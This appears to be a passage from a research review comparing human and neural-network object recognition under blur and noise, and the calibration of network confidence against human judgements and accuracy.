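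Training on one kind of noise did little to help networks with another. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Two more networks were trained on every alteration except one kind of noise. They were highly accurate on the alterations they had seen, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

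Training networks on uniform noise and one other distortion seemed to help a little. But these networks trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and a network trained only on uniform noise also improved when it trained for twice as long, so the second distortion may have contributed little. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people still recognised the objects even though they had never encountered many of these exact distortions.

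### Noise training, image by image and in the brain

In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared retrained networks with people on more than accuracy. They first tested 20 people and eight standard CNNs on objects in either pixel noise, which changes each pixel independently, or correlated noise, which forms cloudy blotches. The table gives the signal strength needed for 50% accuracy, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise), so lower is better.

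| Observer | Pixel noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard CNNs | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People tolerated more noise of both kinds than the networks did. Pixel noise was the easier kind for people but the harder kind for the networks, which is odd because a CNN could learn to average out independent noise.

Jang and colleagues then trained a pretrained VGG-19 further on noisy objects. Training at a single noise level lowered its accuracy on clear pictures, but mixing clear and noisy pictures gave good results over a wide range of noise levels. The final network, trained on both kinds of noise and on clear pictures, tolerated more noise than any of the 20 people. Pixel noise impaired both the network and the people less than correlated noise did.

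In a second experiment, 20 people watched each of 800 pictures emerge slowly from pixel noise and stopped the display when they could name the object, earning more for correct answers at higher noise levels. The noise-trained network's thresholds for individual pictures had a correlation of 0.53 with people's, which accounts for about 28% of the variation between pictures. For a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clear pictures, the correlation was 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. The average thresholds of two random halves of the human group had a correlation of 0.94. Averaging over ten people raises that figure, but the network still doesn't predict much of the variation in people's thresholds.

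Jang and colleagues compared the networks with the human brain using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Eight people viewed 16 pictures in three versions: clear, in pixel noise and in correlated noise. For each visual area, the researchers calculated how similar the activity was for every pair of images. They did the same for each layer of the networks, then correlated the two sets of similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis. From the fourth convolutional layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the standard one did.

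The effect of pixel noise grew from layer to layer in the standard network but shrank in the noise-trained one, as if its later layers were averaging the noise away. Something similar may happen in people. Brain activity in the higher visual areas distinguished the categories about as well in pixel noise as in clear pictures, though not very well in either case.

The trained networks' closer match to the brain is weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems. The noisy pictures had a signal strength of 0.4, at which standard CNNs typically named fewer than half of the objects, while people in the scanner could still tell living from non-living things at least 95% of the time. A network that can still recognise the objects will probably group the pictures more like the brain does, whatever method it uses.

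### Blur training, shape and configuration

People see much more blur than pixel noise in everyday life. Peripheral vision is always coarse, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus are blurred. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, tested whether this experience could explain human robustness by training eight CNNs on ImageNet in three ways. Standard training used only clear pictures. Weak-blur training used 69.4% clear pictures and mostly slight blur in the rest, based on measurements of people's eyes during everyday tasks. Strong-blur training used equal shares of clear pictures and four levels of blur, with standard deviations of up to 8 pixels in pictures 224 pixels wide.

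Training with strong blur made the networks respond to lower spatial frequencies and choose shape over texture in more than 60% of cue-conflict decisions, which is still well below the human figure. The networks also became more accurate on the 17 image sets of modelvshuman, and their answers agreed more with people's. Training with weak blur produced smaller changes in the same direction.

Blur-trained networks also matched human brain activity better, in some cases because they confused objects more. With high-pass filtered pictures, standard CNNs distinguished the objects easily, but activity in people's early visual areas did not distinguish them well, and blur-trained networks were closer to this pattern. In recordings from monkeys, strong blur training improved predictions of activity in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, but not in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, which are more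 closely involved in object recognition.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, asked whether blur training leads to human-like use of global shape. They trained AlexNet on 16 categories, blurring half of the pictures with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and collected 6,817 answers from 170 people online. After this mixed training, the network's accuracy fell with increasing blur much as people's did. Yoshihara and colleagues then tried three other tests:

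- They kept only a narrow band of spatial frequencies in each picture. Mixed training helped with the lower bands but did little for high frequencies, where people remained much better.
- They covered alternate tiles of a picture in grey, which removes local detail but keeps the object's overall arrangement. In an earlier experiment by Keshvari and colleagues, people lost little accuracy on such pictures and a CNN lost a lot. Blur training did not reduce the network's loss.
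- On cue-conflict pictures, the network's preference for shape rose slightly but stayed far below people's.

The network had therefore learned to recognise blurred objects without learning to use configuration as people do. Yoshihara and colleagues got similar results when they varied the blur and when they replaced the first layer with filters modelled on V1. Jang and Tong may have found a larger change in shape preference because they used stronger blur, since their weak-blur networks also changed only a little. But the two studies used different networks and numbers of categories. Stronger blur might also have helped with the grey tiles, which require an observer to link separate pieces and not just prefer shape.

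The order of training also mattered. In another version, Yoshihara and colleagues started with blurred pictures and gradually made them sharper, roughly as an infant's vision develops. This network was hardly more tolerant of blur than one trained only on sharp pictures, even with longer training or different learning rates. Jang and Tong describe the same problem as forgetting. A network can learn to recognise blurred objects early on, but it loses this ability once it has access to fine detail, which gives better results on clear pictures.

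### A training sequence modelled on infant vision

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) produced a lasting effect by training networks on pictures that improved over time. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to change three properties of the pictures.

Blur represents poor visual acuity. In a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 eyesight corresponds to blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and 20/20 eyesight to 0.3 pixels. The program imitates the development of colour vision by mixing the greyscale and colour versions of each picture and raising the share of colour with age.

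For contrast, the program splits the picture into its component waves and deletes those whose power is below a threshold. At age t in months, the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where P_max is the power of the strongest wave and C_t is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The setting β fixes the threshold at birth, and λ affects how quickly it falls. When C_t reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the whole picture remains.

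The main experiments compared three versions of the sequence on a ResNet-50, with each epoch representing one, two or four months of life. The one-month version was the slowest, so it gave the network the longest period of poor vision. After training on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, the standard network had a shape preference of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0% on clear photographs. At four months per epoch, shape preference was 0.70 and accuracy rose slightly to 65.0%. At two months per epoch, shape preference reached 0.83, but accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. At one month per epoch, shape preference reached 0.90, close to the 0.96 measured in people.

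These scores partly reflect selection, because Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a smaller set of photographs and chose three based on accuracy and shape preference. But the chosen settings also raised shape preference on ImageNet, and the middle version did so in eight other network designs, including vision transformers, without further tuning. The middle version also chose the shape's category more often as training went on, so its higher score did not come only from failing to recognise textures.

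Better evidence comes from IllusionBench, a test that the researchers did not use to choose the settings. Its pictures show scenes, such as a forest or a market, arranged to form the shape of an object. A standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on repainted photographs named it in 14.3%. A network trained on the slowest version of the infant sequence reached 36.2%. It still missed most of the shapes, but the improvement suggests that it learned more about global shape than the network trained on repainted photographs.

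It also beat three large models, the best of which was Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%, but that comparison is weaker. According to the main text, the prompt told the large models to look for the shape, but the prompt printed in the methods only asks for the most likely ImageNet class, so a model that named the scene would have followed it correctly. The three models are also older than current ones.

For blurred objects and faces, the two-month version lost accuracy at about the same rate as 20 people in an earlier experiment. Lu and colleagues also tested it on 16 other degradations. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network on noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on a group that included pixelation and JPEG compression. They compared it with people only on blur, so the other gains do not show that it was as robust as people.

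Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes to find out which part of the sequence mattered. The table gives the shape preferences they report in the text.

| Properties that developed | Shape preference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast also contributed most to robustness. Acuity and colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather. Each shape score comes from a single trained network, so small differences such as 0.41 against 0.44 may be due to chance, but the effect of contrast is too large to dismiss as chance.

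Blur may still matter. High frequencies are weak in ordinary photographs, so a threshold on power probably also removes a lot of fine detail. The contrast step may therefore act partly as a blur that adapts to each picture and keeps its strongest patterns. It also lasts longer than the blur step, because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. This could explain why the full sequence avoided the forgetting that Yoshihara and colleagues found with blur alone.

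In another control, Lu and colleagues kept the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour but shuffled the order in which they appeared during training. The network trained in the natural order developed a clearly stronger preference for shape, so the benefit did not come only from the variety of the images.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to video in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained networks without labels on object videos that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, keeping the frames in their natural order. They tested the networks on ten datasets, including corrupted images, cue-conflict pictures and silhouettes. They conclude that the progression of infant vision is a useful way to study how robust vision develops.

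### Why the studies disagree about transfer

Jang and Tong say their results contradict the 2018 claim that training on one degradation does not help with others. The table shows their results, and those of Jang and colleagues, for CNNs tested on degradations the networks were not trained on.

| Training | Clear gains | Little or no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise and correlated noise | Salt-and-pepper noise, high-pass filtering, photographs of vehicles in bad weather | Low-pass filtering |
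| Strong Gaussian blur | Other kinds of blur, four kinds of pixel noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | Low contrast, fog, frost, snow |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. Jang and colleagues and Jang and Tong asked whether a retrained network did better than a standard one. Geirhos and colleagues also compared the retrained network with one trained on the test distortion, which is much harder to match. An accuracy of 14% is above chance but far below 70%.

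Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found almost no transfer from uniform noise to salt-and-pepper noise, but Jang and colleagues (2021) found good transfer to it from Gaussian pixel noise. The 2021 network was pretrained on clear ImageNet photographs and then trained on clear and noisy pictures together, whereas the 2018 networks were trained from scratch. Pretraining may have provided features that still worked in a new kind of noise. The cause remains unclear because the studies also used different designs and noise levels, and neither varied these one at a time.

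In the conference abstract *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) compared several kinds of training in one experiment. They showed people 800 pictures from 16 categories that started with extreme blur or noise and gradually became clearer, with 20 people in each condition. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures that were clear, blurred, or degraded with Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or artificial snow, fog and rain, then measured the networks' thresholds in a similar way.

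Training on blurred images gave the broadest gains, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and a little with blur. Training on weather effects helped less. Parde and colleagues suspect that these effects were too mild, because networks trained on weak noise improved about as little. The severity of the degradation may therefore explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, including the small effects of weak blur.

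All the networks trained on degraded images predicted human thresholds better than the standard networks. Noise-trained networks predicted them best, although a different kind of training had the widest benefits. The abstract does not give the correlations, so the size of these differences is unknown.

Blur training may help so broadly because it teaches networks to use coarse structure, which also survives pixel noise best. Fog lowers the contrast of coarse structure too, which may be why strong blur training did not help with it. But Lu and colleagues' acuity-only network barely improved on noisy images. Its training images became sharper over time, whereas Jang and Tong included blurred images throughout, so the timing of the blur may matter as much as its strength.

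### Human accuracy without the human route

A network trained on degraded images can reach human accuracy on them, but this does not show that people acquired their ability through similar experience, or that the network now recognises objects the way people do.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* analyses the errors of the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on distorted images. It measures one-way confusions, such as calling many cats dogs but few dogs cats, across all pairs of the 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion or on a mixture of noises were more accurate than people, and their overall asymmetry did not differ significantly from people's. But people's asymmetries were spread over 71% of the pairs, compared with 50% for networks trained on one distortion and 58% for those trained on mixtures.

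Some of this difference may come from accuracy alone, because an observer who makes fewer errors has fewer chances to confuse each pair. The breadth figures therefore do not prove that the method is different, but they show that two observers can have similar overall asymmetry scores but different error patterns.

Yoshihara and colleagues tested more directly whether their network had learned a general way to recognise blurred objects. They trained it on sharp and blurred pictures of 15 of the 16 categories, but only sharp pictures of the other. It recognised 19% of the blurred pictures in that category, compared with 78% in the others. When they left out the blurred pictures for eight categories, it recognised 5% of the blurred pictures in those eight, slightly below chance.

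The second result may make the failure look worse than it is, because every blurred training picture belonged to one of the other eight categories, so the network could learn that blur ruled out the first eight. This problem is smaller when only one category lacks blurred examples, but accuracy was still low in that case. A person who has seen a new animal only in sharp photographs can probably recognise it in a moderately blurred one, whereas this network usually needed blurred examples of the same category.

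## Whether confidence matches accuracy, in people and in networks

A network trained on blurred images can match human accuracy and still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A system can refer images to a person for checking when the network's confidence is low, but this works only if confidence and accuracy stay linked as the images get worse.

### Calibration and discrimination

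Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence value p,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where Ŷ is the network's label, Y is the correct label and P̂ is the network's confidence. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right.

A test rarely contains many answers at exactly 0.8. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the answers into M bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

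$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated network has an ECE of 0. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

Discrimination, a separate property, means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

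A network that outputs a confidence of 0.7 for every image and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence does not help anyone find the errors. A network that outputs 0.99 for each right answer and 0.98 for each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly overconfident if it is often wrong. Discrimination is enough for choosing the least certain tenth of a set of images for a person to check, but deciding whether to act on a single answer requires calibration.

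Ratings on a five-step scale let researchers directly test only discrimination. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people take the uncertainty of what they see into account when they report confidence.

### The measures applied to ten photographs

Kabgere's ten photographs illustrate these measures. The network's average softmax confidence on them was 0.61 and it labelled seven correctly, so it was underconfident by about nine percentage points. This gap could easily be due to chance, because a perfectly calibrated network with the same ten confidence values would label 6.1 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

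The expected calibration error (ECE) of such a small sample depends heavily on how the answers are binned. It is 0.09 with one bin and 0.30 with five. Both answers with confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 were wrong, and all five with confidence above 0.6 were right. But a bin of two pictures can only have an accuracy of 0, 50 or 100%, so it will usually show a large gap between confidence and accuracy even if the network is well calibrated.

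Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of the network's seven right answers with each of its three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer had the higher confidence in 15 of them, an AUROC of 0.71. The six exceptions all involve a car (confidence 0.329) or a bird (0.358), which the network labelled correctly but with less confidence than it had in any of its errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, a result at least this good would still occur about 19% of the time.

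The network's confidence also correlated with the average human rating, at about 0.73. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.19 to 0.93 if the pictures were a random sample, but they were not. The human averages also come from a summary that conflicts with the responses Kabgere printed. These figures therefore support no general claim about people or CNNs.

### Why modern networks are overconfident

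Early networks were fairly well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer CNN from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32 photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The table gives the ECE of several networks before and after a correction called temperature scaling.

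| Network and test set | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from training. Networks learn by reducing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose. Deeper and wider networks were also worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. Kabgere's network trained for only five epochs and had probably not reached this stage, which may be why it was not overconfident.

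Temperature scaling divides all of a network's class scores by one number, T, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 lowers the confidence. For an image with scores of 3.0 for airplane, 1.5 for bird and 0.5 for deer, a T of 2 reduces the confidence from 0.766 to 0.569 and leaves the label unchanged. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of labelled images, then use it for every new image.

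### What happens when the images change

Temperature scaling assumes that new images resemble the ones used to choose T, and Guo and colleagues tested it only on images that did. Suppose a network is calibrated on clear photographs, with 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90. If blur lowers the accuracy to 50% but the confidence only to 0.75, the network is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, note that corrections made after training tend to work less well under such shifts. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) likewise describes it as established that uncertainty estimates get worse when the test data differ from the training data.

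*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) trained eight CNN designs on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on shrunken photographs of related things, such as an ibex, which counted as a deer. The networks were right 49.4% of the time, but their average loss was 2.9, which is worse than the 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) that a program would get by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The networks must have given the correct label a very low probability on many of the images they got wrong. The test changed the kind of object shown, and blur or noise might have a different effect.

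### Vision-language models

A VLM answers in text, so researchers measure its confidence in two ways. One uses the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities,

$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

where L is the number of tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, c is 0.6. Simply multiplying them would give 0.36 and make longer answers look less certain.

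The other way is to ask the model how sure it is, which is the only option when a company does not release the token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus for their confidence on images with noise, blur or JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. ECE rose with severity, and the models were overconfident throughout. Models that more often refused to answer were better calibrated.

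*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* compares token probability with stated confidence on the same answers from two small open models. It uses six kinds of image degradation that resemble faults in phone photographs, including glare and low light. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the models' stated confidence did no better than chance. AUROC measures discrimination, so even the best result does not show that the token probabilities were calibrated. It does show that token probabilities can contain information about a model's errors that its stated confidence lacks.

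A model's stated confidence may be unreliable because it depends little on the model's analysis of the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, which wrote an analysis of an image and then rated, from 0 to 10, its confidence in what it had seen. When the experimenters varied parts of the written reasoning, the distribution of ratings stayed nearly the same in about 64 to 73% of cases. For a version of the model with extra training to improve its calibration, the figure was 70 to 79%. That training may have taught the model which ratings are usually appropriate without tying them more closely to the image. These tests did not involve degraded images.

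None of these studies covers the newest large models. Gemini 3.8 Flash named blurred objects about as accurately as people did in Chen's experiment, but that result does not show how well it would estimate its own accuracy on them.

### Half a million human labels

Most image datasets have only one correct label for each picture, so they do not show which pictures people find ambiguous. Peterson and colleagues collected this information for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements by online workers, about 51 per image.

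Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, describe the procedure. The workers saw each picture enlarged from 32×32 to 160×160 pixels and clicked on one of ten labels arranged around it. They had no time limit but were asked to be quick as well as accurate. To start the main task, they had to score at least 75% on each of three practice blocks. Each of the 2,571 workers then labelled 200 images, with an obvious picture after every 20 to check their attention. The researchers excluded 14 people who failed these checks.

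The workers averaged 95% correct, with individual scores from 71% to 100%. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 9% to 100%, so nearly everybody disagreed with the official label on at least one image. According to Peterson and colleagues, about 30% of the images account for most of the disagreement.

The human label distribution for an image is the share of people who chose each label. It measures disagreement between people, which is related to confidence but not the same. If 50 people all answer "cat" but each is only 60% sure, the distribution shows no uncertainty. If 30 answer "cat" and 20 answer "dog", it shows a lot of uncertainty, even if each person is certain.

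Peterson and colleagues also used these distributions to train networks. An ordinary label tells a network that the probability of "bird" should be 1. A human label distribution might instead give bird 0.7 and airplane 0.3. The measure of success is the cross-entropy between the human and network distributions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_{human}(k)\,\ln p_{network}(k)$$

which is high when a network gives a low probability to a label that many people chose. If everyone chose the correct label, it is the same as the ordinary loss.

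The table shows results for a VGG network trained first on the 50,000 ordinary training images and then on 9,000 of the images in CIFAR-10H. It was tested on the remaining CIFAR-10H images and on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newer photographs. Lower values are better.

| Labels in further training | Human labels | Correct labels | Correct labels, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
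| Ordinary labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average human labels for each class | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Human labels for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

The network came closest to people when it learned from people's labels for each image. On the newer photographs, however, learning from the average labels for each class worked almost as well. These averages show that people sometimes confuse cats with dogs, but not which cats look like dogs. Much of the benefit on new images may therefore come from learning which classes are similar, or from training that doesn't push the network toward a confidence of 1.

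When Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch, human labels raised accuracy by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two on the ibex-like images. The labels affected confidence more. The networks were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, so their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the ibex-like images, the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8, below the 2.3 that a program would get by giving every class the same probability.

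### Combining people with networks

If people and networks make different errors, a combination of the two can be more accurate than either. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examines when this happens. Its dataset, ImageNet-16H, contains 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, degraded with four levels of phase noise. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) reports that people made about 7,200 classifications at each level, or six for each photograph. The 145 participants rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high.

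A small invented example shows why calibration matters when combining answers. Suppose that people who report medium confidence are right 70% of the time and that their errors are spread evenly over the other 15 categories, 2% each. A person answers "cat" with medium confidence, and a network gives dog 0.45 and cat 0.40. If their errors are unrelated, each category's combined score is the network's probability times the chance that a person would say "cat" if that category were correct:

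| Category | Network | Chance that a person says "cat" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.280 |
| dog | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

The combined answer is "cat", with a probability of about 96% once the other categories are included. But if the network is overconfident and gives dog 0.99 and cat 0.005, the products are 0.0198 for dog and 0.0035 for cat. The combined answer then becomes "dog", the network's choice rather than the person's, even if the network is often wrong when it outputs 0.99.

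In reality, the errors of people and networks are related, because some pictures are hard for both. The model used by Steyvers and colleagues allows for this. The journal version of *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives an adapted form, in which the person and the network each have a score for every label:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \pi_H \\ \pi_M \end{pmatrix} \sim N\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu_H \\ \mu_M \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_H^2 & \rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M \\ \rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M & \sigma_M^2 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

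H stands for the human and M for the machine. The average scores μ take one value for the correct label and another for wrong labels, and σ measures how much the scores vary. The correlation ρ measures how closely the human and machine scores move together. If ρ is high, a second opinion mostly repeats the first.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with logistic regression. Each team member supports a label in proportion to their confidence, and the regression fits a weight for each member. The method is quick to compute and works for teams of any size. The study tested it on the weakest and strongest noise levels in ImageNet-16H, with five CNNs that had each been trained briefly on noisy images.

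People were more accurate than the networks at the weakest noise level, but most networks were more accurate than people at the strongest. Even at the strongest level, adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. A less accurate partner can therefore still help, provided it gets some images right that the others get wrong.

Confidence contributed little to this gain on noisy images, which came mainly from pooling different answers. When Yáñez and colleagues gave every answer the same confidence, teams that included a person did just as well, and teams made up only of networks did better. The test removed human and network confidence together, so it doesn't show that the human ratings were uninformative. In another task, where people and language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments, removing confidence did lower the teams' accuracy.

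Yáñez and colleagues call confidence calibrated when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which this report calls discrimination. The difference between calibration and discrimination matters less for their method than in the cats and dogs example, because the regression can shrink the weight of a team member who is always too confident.

### Whether people and networks are unsure about the same images

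Mendes and colleagues compared uncertainty image by image. For people, they calculated the entropy of the label distribution,

$$E = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$$

where s_k is the share of people who chose label k. It is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the answers are spread evenly. They applied the same formula to the networks' probabilities, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-N, another relabelled version of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-16H. They tried six ways of estimating the networks' uncertainty. The table gives the correlation between human and network entropy.

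| Images | Standard training | Best of six methods | Training with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

Mendes and colleagues conclude that human and network uncertainty are not correlated, but their results contradict this. The correlations for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H are both weak but statistically significant. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

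*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) provides further evidence that networks tend to fail where people disagree, even if the networks' confidence reflects this only weakly. It scores each CIFAR-10 image as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people correctly say "cat" and 20% say "dog", the score is 0.5. The images that leading networks got wrong had much higher scores than randomly chosen ones.

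The true correlations may also be higher than the measured ones, because a few raters give only a rough estimate of how ambiguous an image is. Suppose 90% of all people would call an image a cat and 10% a dog, so that the entropy of their answers is 0.33. With five raters, there is a 59% chance that all of them say "cat" and the measured entropy is 0. If one of them says "dog", it is 0.50. With 50 raters, the chance that they all say "cat" is only about 0.5%.

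Such random error lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

$$r_{measured} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_H R_M}$$

R_H is the reliability of the human measure, the correlation between two measurements of the same images with different raters. R_M is the reliability of the network's measure. If R_H were 0.5 and R_M were 1, a measured correlation of 0.35 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.49. Mendes and colleagues do not report reliability, so the size of the correction is unknown.

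The correlation was higher on ImageNet-16H, with about six raters per image, than on CIFAR-10H, with about 50, so the number of raters is not the only influence. The wide range of noise in ImageNet-16H probably explains the difference. People and networks both become less certain as noise increases, which produces a correlation across noise levels even if they are unsure about different pictures within each level. On most CIFAR-10H images, people hardly disagree, so there is little human uncertainty for a network to match.

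The rise from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H may not be due to human labels alone. The ResNet-50 with standard training was trained only on the original photographs, but human labels exist only for the noisy versions, so the network trained on those labels was probably also trained on noisy pictures. Mendes and colleagues would have needed to train another network on the same noisy pictures with ordinary labels to isolate the effect of the human labels.

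The near-zero correlation for CIFAR-N is harder to explain. Its images belong to the same ten classes as those in CIFAR-10H, and having fewer raters should weaken a correlation of 0.22 but not nearly eliminate it. An error in matching the human labels to the images would produce such a drop, but the published results are not enough to tell whether this happened.

CIFAR-10H has enough raters to measure how reliable its human entropies are. Researchers could randomly split the people who labelled each image into two halves and correlate the halves' entropies, much as Jang and colleagues did with human noise thresholds. A network's 0.24 could then be compared with the agreement between two groups of people.

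## How confidence is computed from the evidence

Calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, but not how an observer arrives at a confidence rating. To investigate this, psychologists have studied cases where confidence does not match accuracy. For example, people can be equally accurate on two sets of images but more confident about one of them.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

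When people judge the average tilt of eight small striped patches, higher contrast makes the task easier and more variation in tilt makes it harder. Raising both by the right amounts keeps accuracy the same but increases what researchers call stimulus energy, and people are usually more confident at high energy. The same happens when people judge which of two overlaid gratings has the higher contrast and the experimenter strengthens both. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* reports that people gave higher confidence ratings and answered about 31 milliseconds faster when images had more evidence for the correct answer, although the data favoured equal sensitivity by about nine to one.

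The positive-evidence account explains this by assuming that people compare the evidence for both answers when they choose, but rate their confidence mainly by the evidence for the answer they chose. If the evidence for "left" rises from 2 to 6 and the evidence for "right" rises from 1 to 5, the difference is still 1 and the choice is no easier, but confidence rises because the evidence for "left" has tripled.

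The other account, the signal-and-variance-increase hypothesis, does not require people to ignore anything. It holds that higher energy changes the internal evidence itself, moving the averages for the two answers further apart and spreading out the values around each average. Suppose that a single number x sums up the evidence, with positive values favouring "clockwise" and negative values "counterclockwise". It varies from image to image with a standard deviation of s, around an average of m for clockwise images and −m for counterclockwise ones. An observer who goes by the sign of x and computes confidence as 1/(1 + e^−|x|) would get these results:

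| Energy | m | s | Accuracy | Answers with confidence above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 7% |
| High | 1 | 2 | 69% | 38% |

Doubling both m and s leaves the overlap between the two answers unchanged but makes the values of x more extreme, so the same formula gives higher confidence.

The formula is perfectly calibrated at low energy. At high energy, a calibrated observer would halve x before applying it, and average confidence would then be the same in both conditions. The second account therefore assumes that people's mistake is failing to adjust fully for the greater spread, rather than ignoring contrary evidence.

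### Networks with no rule for ignoring evidence

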